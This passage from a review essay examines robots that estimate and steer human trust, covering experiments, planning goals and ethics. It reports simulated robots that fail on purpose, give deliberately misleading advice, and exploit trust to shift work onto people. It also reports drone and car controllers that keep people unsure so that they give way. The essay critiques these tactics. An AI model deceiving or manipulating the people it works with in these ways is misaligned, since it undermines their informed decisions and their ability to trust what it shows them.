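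The larger study also measured trust with a 14-item questionnaire. The average score was 44.0 out of 100 before the experiment, 44.9 after participants worked with the comparison robot and 50.7 after they worked with the trust-aware one (*p* = 0.03 for the difference between the robots). However, two of the items are about how often the robot provides feedback and communicates with people, and a robot that asks for help does more of both. Ratings 40 points higher on those two items alone would account for almost the whole difference.

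### Taking the route people expect

A robot may know a better way to do a job than its supervisor does, but using it can look like a mistake to the supervisor. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), people supervised a simulated robot that ran errands on a map, such as bringing coffee to a room. The robot's map was more accurate than theirs. The robot could take the shortest route on the person's map, or a more efficient route that looked impossible on three of the four maps people saw.

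In each of ten rounds, people chose whether to watch the robot, which let them stop it, or earn extra points by labelling pictures. After every round they answered Muir's four questions about trust. If their score was in the lower half of the scale, the trust-aware robot took the route they expected on the next errand. If it was in the upper half, the robot took the more efficient route. Because the robot didn't have to infer trust from behaviour, the experiment tests how it plans but not how well it can estimate trust.

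The plan depends on people watching less as they trust more, because a surprising route can't lower the trust of someone who isn't looking. In the groups without the trust-aware robot, people who trusted more did watch less, in an estimated 23% of rounds at the highest of four trust levels compared with 72% at the lowest.

The researchers recruited 79 people and compared the trust-aware robot with three others: one that always took the expected route, one that always took the lower-cost route, and one that chose at random. For each robot, they added the cost of its routes to the minutes people spent watching it. The total averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always took the expected route.

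Nearly all of that difference comes from one map. On the first three maps, the expected route had costs of 8, 12 and 17, and the lower-cost route had costs of 6, 6 and 8. On the fourth, the costs were 500 and 19. People saw the fourth map only when their trust was at the highest level, so the robot that always met expectations took the 500-cost route whenever trust was that high. Six rounds on that map would add 3,000 to its total. If the fourth map had been like the third, the total costs of the two routes could have differed by no more than about 90 over ten rounds.

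In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the more efficient route. Trust rose fastest with the robot that always took the expected route, but not significantly faster than with the trust-aware robot.

Zahedi and colleagues excluded anyone who watched three rounds or fewer because they thought these people had seen too little of the robot. This seems to have removed between a quarter and a third of the people in each comparison, and some of them may have stopped watching because they trusted the robot. The robot's map was also always correct, so people lost nothing by looking away. Like the experiment with the table-clearing arm, this one can't show what happens when people trust a robot more than they should.

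### Becoming more careful when trust falls

The robots described so far plan ahead to avoid losing trust or being stopped, while Xu and Dudek's "trust-seeking" robots react after trust falls. The robot continually estimates its supervisor's trust and switches to more conservative control when the estimate drops. The framework also lets people without expertise train the robot while helping it. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots* gives the aims as better performance, fewer interventions and greater trust.

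Xu tested the approach in a user study with a simulated drone and a field trial with a self-driving electric vehicle, and reports efficiency gains in both. The field trial is valuable because passengers in a real vehicle risk more than points. In any design of this kind, though, the robot's caution might help regardless of how trust has changed. Comparing the robot with one that is always equally cautious, or one that becomes cautious whenever it performs badly, would be a good test of whether estimating trust adds anything.

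### Showing more or less information

A robot can also respond to trust by changing what it tells people. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) simulated a mission in which a person searches 15 buildings that may contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommends light or heavy armour, and it is right 70% of the time. A search in light armour takes 3 seconds if the building is safe and 23 if it isn't, because the person gets hurt. A search in heavy armour always takes 7 seconds.

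The robot can give its recommendation alone, with a bar showing how much danger it senses, or with both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to fit a model in which trust and workload are each high or low. The model estimates trust from whether people follow the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to decide.

They then computed three policies that weigh good decisions against fast ones. The policy that weighs them equally never shows the images, because people take too long to study them. The other two put much more weight on good decisions, and show the images when the person's trust is very likely to be high. This is meant to make people check advice they might otherwise follow blindly, so these policies sometimes work to reduce trust.

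In two online tests, with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive policies' results fell between those of the fixed ones. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but slow responses, while showing only the recommendation led to faster but worse decisions. One adaptive policy led to better decisions than always showing the danger bar, but people took longer to make them.

The researchers present this as a way for designers to choose a trade-off between accuracy and speed. It doesn't yet show that adapting to trust is worthwhile, because a robot that showed the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also have intermediate accuracy and speed. To show that adapting helps, the adaptive robot would have to be more accurate than the random one at the same speed.

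Trusting the robot wasn't much use in this task. When it recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. Someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would take 7 seconds. The images helped because people could use them to look for gunmen themselves.

The model's "trust" is also nearly the same as agreement with the recommendation. In the model, people with low trust reject the recommendation 99.7% of the time, and people with high trust follow it 97.9% of the time. The tests measured decisions and response times, so they don't show whether the adaptive robot changed how much people said they trusted it.

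In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues plan a robot that decides when to explain its advice based on estimates of the person's trust and ability. In their first study, 36 people played the code-breaking game Mastermind with and without a robot's suggestions. Explaining which features mattered most helped strong players reject bad advice and accept good advice, but helped weaker players only to accept good advice. This is a reason to fit explanations to the person. The study collected data for the adaptive robot but did not test it.

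### Adapting to something other than trust

A robot can gain people's trust by adapting to them, even if it doesn't estimate their trust. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a robot that shared control with a person estimated how willing that person was to change their plan. It guided the person towards the better goal if they were willing to change, and went along with a worse goal if they insisted on it. People trusted this robot more than one that did not adapt (*p* = 0.01).

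A 2026 pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested a robot that responded to people's mood. At Laurentian University in Canada, 29 people each sat alone in a room with Misty II, a small mobile robot, and tried to solve a mystery. They had five minutes to find the right suspect among 24 by asking the robot yes-or-no questions, then ten minutes to locate a missing robot using technical logs. The robot had the answers for the first task but could offer only general advice on the second.

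One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when it inferred that the person was frustrated or stuck. The other answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. Both versions ran without a human operator, so people also experienced the robot's delays and misunderstandings.

In the 24 sessions where the robot understood speech well enough, people trusted the responsive version much more than the neutral one. The responsive version scored 67 out of 100 on one questionnaire, compared with 39 for the neutral version, and 77 on another, compared with 59. Average accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.47).

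In the other five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. When the researchers included these sessions and adjusted for people's language and attitudes towards robots, the responsive version's advantage was only about 7 points on each questionnaire, and both 95% intervals included zero. The researchers point out that a robot can't respond to someone it doesn't understand, but robots outside the laboratory will meet such people too, so the result from all 29 sessions is a better guide to what users can expect.

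The study doesn't show that the extra trust was undeserved, either. People may have trusted the responsive robot more partly because it was more useful. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, against 68% for the neutral one. With the responsive robot, 9 of 14 people identified the right suspect, compared with 3 of 10 with the neutral one (*p* = 0.10), but a sample this small could have missed a real improvement.

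### Models that still need a test

Some recent work has estimated trust but not yet used the estimate. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a robot that works beside a person on a chemistry task. People compared different ways for the robot to move, and a program learned to predict from their behaviour which ones they trusted more. The researchers next plan to test having the robot use these predictions to adjust its speed and how close it comes to the person.

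In Naderi and colleagues' experiment with foam bricks, people became less willing to give the robot another chance after its second failure. The researchers therefore suggest a simpler approach, in which the robot counts its errors and, past some limit, asks a person to confirm its actions or switches to a safer option. They haven't tested this, but it would make a good comparison for any robot that estimates trust. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* went on to report an in-person study, in which people using a steering wheel and pedals encountered three versions of the lane-merging controller for 20 merges each.

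The table compares the main experiments. Only the last one used a physical robot.

| Study | What the robot did | People tested | Compared with | Stated trust | Task results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangalindan and colleagues, larger study | Asked for help when estimated trust was low | 18 | Never asking | Higher | Higher scores |
| Mangalindan and colleagues, earlier study | Asked for help when estimated trust was low | 5 | Always asking on hard objects | Not reported | Higher median, no significance test |
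| Zahedi and colleagues | Took the expected route when reported trust was low | 79 recruited | Expected, cheaper or random routes | Higher than with cheaper or random routes | Lower cost than always taking expected routes, mostly from one map |
| Akash and colleagues | Varied information with estimated trust and workload | 100 and 97 | Fixed amounts of information | Not reported | Between the fixed extremes on accuracy and speed |
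| *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* | Offered help and encouragement based on inferred mood | 29, with 24 in the main analysis | Mostly answering questions | Higher in the main analysis, uncertain with all 29 | No reliable difference |

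## Should the robot seek high trust, accurate trust or task success?

In most of these experiments, the robot was good enough at its job that more trust also meant a better score, so a robot built to be trusted would have behaved much like one built to score points. The two behave differently when the robot is bad at part of its job.

### An arm that drops the glass

Chen and colleagues simulated a version of their table-clearing arm that fails with the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting it try scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should always take the glass themselves. But the arm has to reach for every object at some point and can't speak, so it can only try to make the person more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

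The researchers allowed the arm to fail on purpose and computed the policy with the highest expected score. Under this policy, the arm first reaches for the can of fish to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably low already, and the arm goes for the glass. If the person lets it take the can, their trust is probably high, so the arm deliberately fails with the bottles before it reaches for the glass. By then the person trusts it less and will probably step in.

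They also computed a policy to maximize trust, using the same arm and the same model of the person. Under this policy, the arm starts with the glass. People trust the arm least at the beginning, so they are most likely to stop it then, and if they do, they don't see it break anything. If they let it try and it fails, trust falls less than it would later, because in the model a failure lowers trust more when trust is high.

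Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the average score was −1.36 for the policy that maximised the score and −1.65 for the one that maximised trust. The first policy was bound to score higher, because the simulated people followed the same model that the arm planned with, and that policy is by design the one that scores best under the model. The difference is small, at about 0.06 standard deviations. Stopping the arm at the glass in one extra run out of 27 would raise the average score by the same amount.

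The deliberate failures also depend on how the task is scored. The researchers had cut the reward for each bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so failing with all three gave up at most 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the arm take the glass. At the original 1 point per bottle, the required drop could be as high as 38 percentage points.

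Chen and colleagues are only half right to describe this as calibrating trust to the robot's abilities. The person ends up with a better idea of how the arm handles glasses but a worse idea of how it handles bottles. The model can't represent the error about bottles because it has only one number for trust.

The researchers did not test this policy on people. Someone who watches the arm lift a can and then drop three bottles in a row might become suspicious, or might decide that it is bad with bottles but still let it take the glass.

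Because children may trust robots too much, *Trust Calibration Through Intentional Errors* similarly suggests that robots could reduce that trust by making deliberate errors, such as being inaccurate or unresponsive.

If people find out that a robot makes errors on purpose, they could lose trust in more than its performance. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a straightforward handover with a playfully deceptive one. People enjoyed the deceptive version more and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. These people knew that the robot was teasing them, so the result may not apply to someone who discovers afterwards that a robot dropped things on purpose.

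### Advice that is meant to be ignored

A robot that gives advice can take advantage of low trust more directly. Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first, then advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The simulation counts both injuries and lost time, which combine into these costs:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
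|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

In the reverse-psychology model, the chance that a person follows the robot's advice equals their trust in it, and otherwise they do the opposite. Suppose their trust is 0.2 and the robot is sure that a site is safe, so the penalty is 6 if they go without gear and 50 if they wear it. If the robot advises them to go without gear, they do so only 20% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 50 = 41.2. If it advises them to wear the gear, they go without it 80% of the time, and the average penalty is 14.8. A robot that only minimises this penalty will give the misleading advice to wear the gear.

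The person then finds no threat, concludes that the robot was wrong and trusts it even less, which makes the next piece of misleading advice work better. Very low trust is therefore about as useful to this robot as very high trust. The robot even misleads some people whose trust is slightly above 0.5. In the simulation a failure counts twice as much as a success, so the robot can make these people thoroughly distrust it faster than it can win them over.

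If the robot instead assumes that people who distrust it will ignore it and use their own judgement, it gives honest advice. It would gain nothing by misleading them, and they do better with its information than with their own.

Much therefore depends on whether people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot says. Guo and colleagues cite research on how people deal with each other, but their own study had no participants. Doing the opposite is reasonable for someone who thinks the robot's yes-or-no advice is wrong 80% of the time. But most people who distrust a robot probably think its advice is of little use either way, so it makes more sense for them to ignore it.

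### Paying the robot to gain trust

To discourage misleading advice, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust. At site *k* it is worth

80 / (1 + *e*^(0.5*k*))

points, or about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. The robot earns it whenever its advice matches what the person finds, so in practice it is a bonus for correct advice. With the bonus, the robot is honest in most situations early in the mission, but still misleads distrustful people at the last site.

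The table shows the average total reward, with the person's final trust in brackets, when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot's scans are accurate.

| Robot assumes that distrustful people | What they really do | Task reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | The opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
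| Use their own judgement | The opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |
| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |

If people do the opposite of the robot's advice, as the robot assumes, the bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points, or about 8%. If they don't, the bonus raises the score by 46 points, because it stops the robot from giving misleading advice that wouldn't have worked. When trust starts at 0.67 instead, the bonus lowers the score by at most 3 points.

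Guo and colleagues argue that misleading people may help in the short term but will damage the relationship later, for instance because people stop using the robot. They may well be right, but the simulation doesn't show this, because the simulated person never gives up on the robot and misleading them keeps working indefinitely. Threats are partly random, so even an honest robot with perfect scans is right only about 75% of the time. With these weights, trust in it settles at about 0.6, and the person follows its good advice 60% of the time. If the robot always advises the opposite of what it wants, trust settles at about 0.14, and the person rejects the advice, as the robot intended, 86% of the time. An argument against misleading advice therefore has to rest on something the score leaves out.

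The size of the bonus was also arbitrary. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) gives a way to choose it so that the team loses no more than a fixed number of points. For example, if there are ten sites and the designer is willing to lose 30 points, the robot could get a bonus of 3 points for each correct piece of advice. Its bonuses can total at most 30 points, so it never gains by giving up more than 30 points on the task.

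The general version gives each level of trust a value, Φ, and pays the robot for the change at every step:

bonus = *γ* × Φ(new trust) − Φ(old trust)

Here *γ* is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted bonuses over *N* steps, the middle terms cancel and leave *γ*^*N* × Φ(final trust) − Φ(starting trust). The starting trust is the same whatever the robot does, so only the final trust can affect its choices. If *γ*^*N* × Φ varies by no more than 30 points over all possible endings, the robot can't lose more than 30 points on the task by trying to earn the bonus.

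The researchers tested this on a simulated person who does the opposite of what the robot recommends when distrustful. At the first site, the robot estimated the danger at 6%, so the honest advice was to go without gear. With no bonus, the robot misled the person when their trust was below about one half. With a limit of 30 points, it was honest at more levels of trust, and with a limit of 300, it was honest in most cases. However, a limit of 300 is not very strict, because the typical loss at a site in the earlier simulation was only about 50 points. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

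### When the robot and the person want different things

The robots discussed so far shared a score with the person. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers robots with goals of their own. Trust here means the assumption that a robot is simply pursuing its goal and isn't acting to influence anyone. This is closer to believing in a robot's integrity than in its ability.

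In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, and each would rather the other did the carrying. If the robot acts straightforwardly, it brings all four plates, which is worth 2.4 points to the robot and 4 to the person. But it can instead bring one plate and stop. A trusting person concludes that carrying plates must be hard for the robot, and brings two more. The robot then gets 2.8 points and the person gets 2, so the robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short.

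The trick works even on a person who knows the robot might be trying to influence them, if they start with no idea how hard carrying is for it. It fails if this suspicious person was already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot.

Misleading behaviour can also leave the person better off. In a simulation, a simulated person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that the robot cared little about the goal, so the person took over. Both did better than when the robot pushed straightforwardly. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's behaviour, the pulling wasted effort and could make the robot do worse.

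Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar strategy on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials it always helped, and in five others it began by unbalancing the pendulum. The researchers wanted people to do more of the work. This could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients get too little exercise if a robot helps too much.

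People applied more effort with the robot that unbalanced the pendulum (*p* < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time (*p* < 0.05). They also misread this robot, although they felt they understood it about as well as the helpful one. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45.

The researchers conclude that the robot misled people into working harder. The survey supports the claim that people were misled, but they may have worked harder because a falling pendulum needs more correction, whatever they thought the robot wanted. A version in which the pendulum started off balance by itself would help to separate these explanations. The robot also followed a fixed rule and never estimated anyone's trust.

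A robot has less reason to mislead someone whose priorities it shares. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a robot that infers a person's priorities during the task and adopts them. When the robot started with a poor idea of what people valued, adapting in this way improved their trust and their view of its performance. In simulations, sharing the person's values mattered for trust when the task was risky. But a robot can share a person's goal and still have reason to mislead them, as the robot that gave misleading advice did.

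### Getting drivers to give way

Some robots need people to give way to them. If an automated car always backs off, drivers may learn to block it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that a common method for influencing people became less effective as they got used to the robot, and that robots kept their influence better when their actions were harder to predict.

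*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a drone controller that earned extra reward when people were more uncertain about what the drone was trying to do. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while the drone crossed their path, 25 times with this controller and 25 times with a predictable one. In practice, the first controller switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. The drone spent significantly less time in reverse with it than with the predictable controller, which means that people let the drone go first more often. The first controller's goal is close to the opposite of calibrated trust, since it rewards the drone when people understand it less.

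*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* tries to balance this kind of influence against trust in its lane-merging car. Thirty drivers each encountered three versions of the car, 20 times per version.

- The transparent version tried to make drivers sure of what it would do, and preferably sure that it would back off.
- The unpredictable version tried to keep them unsure, with a slight preference for making them think it would push in.
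- The switching version used one of these two modes in each encounter.

Afterwards, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to behave safely and how comfortable they had felt.

| Version | Median trust | Median comfort | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | Drivers yielded least, and less as they got used to it |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Drivers yielded more than to the transparent version |
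| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | No detectable difference from the switching version |

The researchers measured yielding by how far drivers advanced along their lane. They conclude that the switching version kept the influence of the unpredictable one while losing less trust. The difference in trust was significant (*p* = 0.013, against a threshold of 0.017), but the switching car's median rating was still only 3, so at least half of the drivers rated it below the middle of the scale.

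The car switched to its unpredictable mode if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if its belief that the driver expected it to back off was above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It returned to its transparent mode once neither was true. Drivers' trust ratings did not affect the switching. Since the car spent some encounters in each mode, its trust rating might fall between the other two even if it switched at random, and the study did not include a randomly switching version for comparison.

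The "trust" part of the car's goal doesn't represent trust very well either. The car's penalty is 0 when a driver is certain that it will back off, only 0.10 when the driver is certain that it will push in, and about 0.93 when the driver thinks both are equally likely. The formula therefore rewards the car almost entirely for being predictable, even if drivers think it is dangerous. It also doesn't measure whether the driver's belief is correct.

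The researchers argue that a car loses influence by being predictable, not by being polite. In their simulation, a car that predictably pushed in was no better at making drivers yield than one that predictably backed off. But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they were sure what the car would do, so this result follows from the programming. Real drivers might well give way to a car that always pushes in, and the user study didn't include such a car.

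### Writing calibration into the goal

None of these goals requires the person's trust to be accurate. A planner may produce accurate or inaccurate trust, depending on which raises the score. The table shows what different goals reward, using the example of the arm that is good with bottles and bad with glasses.

| Goal | What it rewards | What the arm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest trust | A high rating, deserved or not | Reach for the glass early, so that people stop it before it fails |
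| Highest team score | The right one of them taking each object, whatever the person believes | Fail with bottles on purpose |
| The robot's own reward | Whatever gets the person to do what suits the robot | Pretend that bottles are hard to lift |
| Enough trust for each job | Trust above the minimum that the job needs | Hand the glass over to the person |
| Accurate trust | Beliefs that match the robot's abilities | Show that it can grip bottles and can't grip glasses |

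*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes a fourth goal, "satisficing" trust, which means that a person trusts the robot at least enough for the job. If they trust it too little, the robot can try to raise their trust, or the team can lower the amount of trust the job requires by giving the person more control. Giving the person more control would suit the arm well, because someone who takes the glass themselves doesn't need to trust the arm with it. A person can meet the minimum and still trust the robot too much, so Webb and Hunt also allow for reducing trust, for example with a timely warning about what the robot can't do. They outline the full approach but have not yet tested it as a whole.

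Designers could also reward the robot when people rely on it correctly. In the armour experiment by Akash and colleagues, the robot's goal included penalties that depended on whether people were right to follow its recommendation. This targets what matters for the task, but people can make the right decision even when their beliefs about the robot are wrong.

Designers who want accurate trust have to define it and reward the robot for it. *CRiDiT* (2026), which is about AI systems rather than robots, counts trust as calibrated if the gap between the person's estimated trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness is no larger than some threshold. A robot could lose points in proportion to that gap. The planner by Lee, Fong and colleagues already does something similar for each of a robot's abilities.

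With such a penalty for each type of object, failing on purpose with bottles would lower the arm's score. Suppose the arm succeeds with 95% of bottles, but its deliberate failures lead the person to believe it succeeds with only 40%. Its score before the penalty might be the same as if it had conveyed its weakness honestly, but the gap for bottles would be 55 percentage points. The arm would do better to show its limits directly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists several ways for a robot to do this, including movements that express what it can't do and telling people how reliable it is. It also proposes introductory sessions in which people see a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised.

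Choosing what level of trust a robot should aim for is harder. The reward-shaping method of Guo, Yang and Shi can also reward a robot for moving trust towards a chosen level, although they simulated only the version that raises trust. In their earlier simulation, an honest robot that was right 75% of the time would end up with trust of about 0.6, because each failure counted twice as much as a success. A target of 0.75 would therefore reward the robot for making people trust it more than its record alone would lead them to. With a target of 0.6, people would keep underestimating how often it was right.

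A robot can also make a person's trust accurate by performing worse. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the person expects 60%, it could match that expectation by deliberately failing in a third of the attempts that would have succeeded. Accurate trust therefore can't be the only goal. The robot also needs a reward for doing the task well, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

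## Is it right to let measured trust steer a robot?

Whatever goal a designer chooses, letting a robot estimate people's trust and act on the estimate needs a justification. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. People come to harm when their trust doesn't match what a robot can do.
2. A robot can estimate a person's trust well enough to notice the mismatch.
3. The robot can change that trust in a predictable way.
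4. Changing it helps the person more than simpler measures would.

All four conditions have to hold. For example, if a printed warning would work just as well, it doesn't matter how accurately the robot can estimate trust.

### Does misplaced trust cause harm?

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite harmful overtrust in AI when people make risky financial decisions, tell enemy fighters from civilians or identify food. They conclude that deserving trust matters more than having it, and that people should trust a system as much as it deserves.

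But people get hurt because of what they do, and they may do it however much or little they trust the robot. Everett and colleagues also describe people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy on moral questions but change their judgements after hearing its advice. Correcting these people's trust might not change their behaviour. Many errors in trust are also harmless because they don't change whether the person relies on the robot.

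Trust still matters when a decision is close, or when a person hasn't yet done anything the robot could observe. The first premise is therefore true in a narrower form, which is that misplaced trust does harm when it leads someone to wrongly rely on a robot or wrongly stop it.

### How precise does the estimate need to be?

Suppose a home robot carries pans of boiling water from the hob to the sink, and spills one in 50. Its owner trusts it too much and thinks it spills one in 1,000. A successful trip scores 1 point because it saves the owner some effort, a spill loses 200 points because it could scald someone, and a trip where the owner carries the pan instead scores 0. The robot is worth using only if it succeeds more than 99.5% of the time. At its actual success rate of 98%, it loses about 3 points per trip on average.

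The owner's mistake is dangerous but small. The gap between 98% and 99.9% is only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang's Beta model had a typical error of 0.072, nearly four times as large, when predicting trust ratings, which aren't quite the same as expected success rates. As the stakes rise, the threshold for relying on a robot moves closer to 100%, so the robot's estimate of trust has to be more precise. Robots may therefore be worst at detecting overtrust when it is most dangerous.

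Questionnaires have a similar problem. Beltrão and colleagues asked people to describe their trust in face-recognition technology by choosing one of seven phrases, from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers had to merge the phrases into four groups before people in different groups had reliably different scores on a trust questionnaire in both studies.

A defender of adaptation can reply that a rough estimate is enough for many jobs, such as clearing the wine glass, where the threshold was only 75%. The second premise is plausible for wine glasses but weak for boiling water.

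### Can a robot change trust predictably?

A robot changes people's trust most predictably through its performance. Apologies and explanations are less dependable and have small average effects. Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether making an AI system easier to interpret increases trust in it.

This is a particular problem when people trust a robot too much. A capable robot can raise trust honestly by doing its job well, but to lower trust through its performance, it would have to fail deliberately. It could honestly warn people instead, but they can ignore a warning. According to Everett and colleagues, people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them little spare attention, and they may also trust it more when that suits them. An owner who is busy and dislikes carrying pans may therefore dismiss the robot's warning.

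The third premise therefore holds best for averages and for raising trust. A robot has no dependable and honest way to lower one person's trust slightly.

### Other ways to handle the hot pan

The fourth premise depends on what else the robot could do.

The best solution is to make the robot more reliable. If engineers cut its spills to one in 1,000, the owner's trust becomes accurate without changing, and each trip gains 0.8 points on average instead of losing 3. But this may take years, or cost more than anyone will pay for a kitchen robot.

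In the meantime, the robot could state its confidence, for example by saying "I spill about one pan in 50." To do this, it needs to know its own spill rate but nothing about the owner. In Desai and colleagues' slalom experiment, people changed how they shared the driving with a robot when it indicated its confidence, though the change was unrelated to their trust. The message has to be specific, because an owner who hears "I may make mistakes" learns nothing new.

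The robot could also respond to risk and to what people are doing. If a child comes near, or the owner walks away while the robot is holding a pan, it could put the pan down. This works equally well whether the owner overtrusts the robot or doubts it but is busy. But the robot doesn't learn why the owner relied on it. An estimate of trust could be useful here, because an owner who overtrusts the robot needs information, while a busy one who doubts it needs help.

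A robot that asks "Shall I carry this?" gives its owner control but doesn't correct the owner's mistaken idea of how often it spills. Someone who expects one spill in 1,000 will say yes. The question works much better if the robot gives its spill rate first.

Finally, the robot could refuse to carry hot pans, whatever the owner thinks of it. This prevents every spill by the robot and requires no model of the owner's mind. But suppose another owner has a tremor and spills one pan in ten. This person loses 20 points on average when they carry a pan themselves and 3 when the robot carries it, so a blanket refusal would leave them much worse off.

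Vinanzi and colleagues discuss refusal as part of "intelligent disobedience", the study of when a robot should decline an instruction as unsafe or unethical. They ask whether a robot should refuse outright or only advise strongly against the instruction. For the pan, strong advice seems better if only the owner is at risk, and refusal seems better if a child is standing by the sink.

Adapting to trust can turn out worse than warning everybody. Suppose 100 owners ask the robot to carry a pan. Thirty of them overtrust it, and the other 70 know the risk and have a good reason to accept it, such as a tremor. Each warning loses 0.1 points because it takes up the owner's time, and it always persuades those who overtrust the robot to carry the pan themselves. Warning everybody loses 10 points. A robot that correctly identifies 24 of the 30, and warns nobody else, loses only 2.4 points on warnings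 but about 18 more on the six people it misses.

In this example, warning everybody is better unless each warning takes away more than about 0.24 points. That could happen if people became so tired of the warnings that they stopped listening. An estimate of trust is therefore most useful when help burdens or annoys people who don't need it. It seems better to give everyone a short safety warning.

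### Failing on purpose

Suppose the robot deliberately drops an empty pan so that its owner will stop giving it full ones. The owner ends up with a more accurate view of how well the robot handles hot pans, but that view rests on false evidence, because they think they watched the robot try and fail when it wasn't trying.

This is deception even if it prevents a burn. It also takes a decision away from the owner, who might have chosen differently if the robot had told them its spill rate.

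Few people object to the staged emergencies in fire drills and flight simulators, but office workers know that drills happen, and pilots know they are in a simulator. An owner could similarly agree in advance to occasional tests. They might then dismiss a real failure as a test, though, which would be dangerous if the robot had just developed a fault. The robot could avoid this by saying that it is about to demonstrate a spill, and then tipping out some cold water.

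### Is ignoring trust neutral?

Another defence of adaptation is that every robot action affects trust anyway, so designers who refuse to think about trust still influence it without knowing how. For example, the robot that reached for the wine glass first was not meant to worry anyone, but people often stopped it.

This is a good argument for predicting how a robot's actions will affect people, but it doesn't justify every way of influencing them. Changing someone's opinion as a side effect of doing a job is different from choosing actions in order to change it. A planner that chooses actions for that purpose will use whatever works, which in simulations has included dropping bottles on purpose and giving misleading advice.

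The argument also doesn't show that a robot needs to estimate each person's trust. A fixed order of tasks, with bottles first for everyone, takes trust into account too. One sensible compromise is to let a robot use its predictions to avoid creating false beliefs, without rewarding it for raising or lowering trust.

### Informing people and influencing them by other means

A robot informs people when it gives them evidence of what it can do, such as "I spill one pan in 50," which they can examine and reject. It can also change their trust with a warm voice, a sad face or a staged failure, but none of these is good evidence of how well it grips a pan.

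A useful test of a method for influencing trust is whether it would still work if the robot explained what it was doing. A robot can tell someone its spill rate and explain that this is to help them decide, and the spill rate is just as informative. But if a robot drops a pan to seem clumsy and explains why, the person will know the drop was deliberate and have no reason to think the robot is clumsy.

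The order of tasks is a harder case. When a robot handles three bottles before it reaches for a glass, each success gives the person real evidence of what it can do. This seems fair if the robot is also good with glasses, but the same three successes could mislead if it drops nine glasses out of ten. A robot can therefore deceive people with true evidence by choosing what they see. In consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice has similarly held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

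Reassurance isn't always wrong, because a calm voice may help a frightened person listen to what the robot is saying. Reassurance becomes objectionable when the robot offers it instead of the facts, or uses it to keep someone from acting on them.

### Consent

Vinanzi and colleagues argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them, especially if it does so continuously or without asking questions. They also want designers to make these assessments explainable and open to challenge, particularly when they affect a person's autonomy or whether the robot intervenes. They mainly discuss robots that judge whether people are trustworthy, but their argument applies equally well to robots that estimate how much people trust them.

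The kitchen robot could tell its owner, "I think you may be relying on me too much, because you've left the room three times while I was carrying a pan." The owner might reply that the doorbell rang each time. Letting the owner object respects their autonomy and corrects the robot's estimate, which would stay wrong if the robot kept it hidden.

The owner of a home robot can agree to monitoring when they set it up, but visitors haven't agreed and young children can't. People who know about the monitoring may also change their behaviour, which could make the estimates of their trust less accurate. This is a drawback of asking for consent, but it hardly justifies monitoring people secretly.

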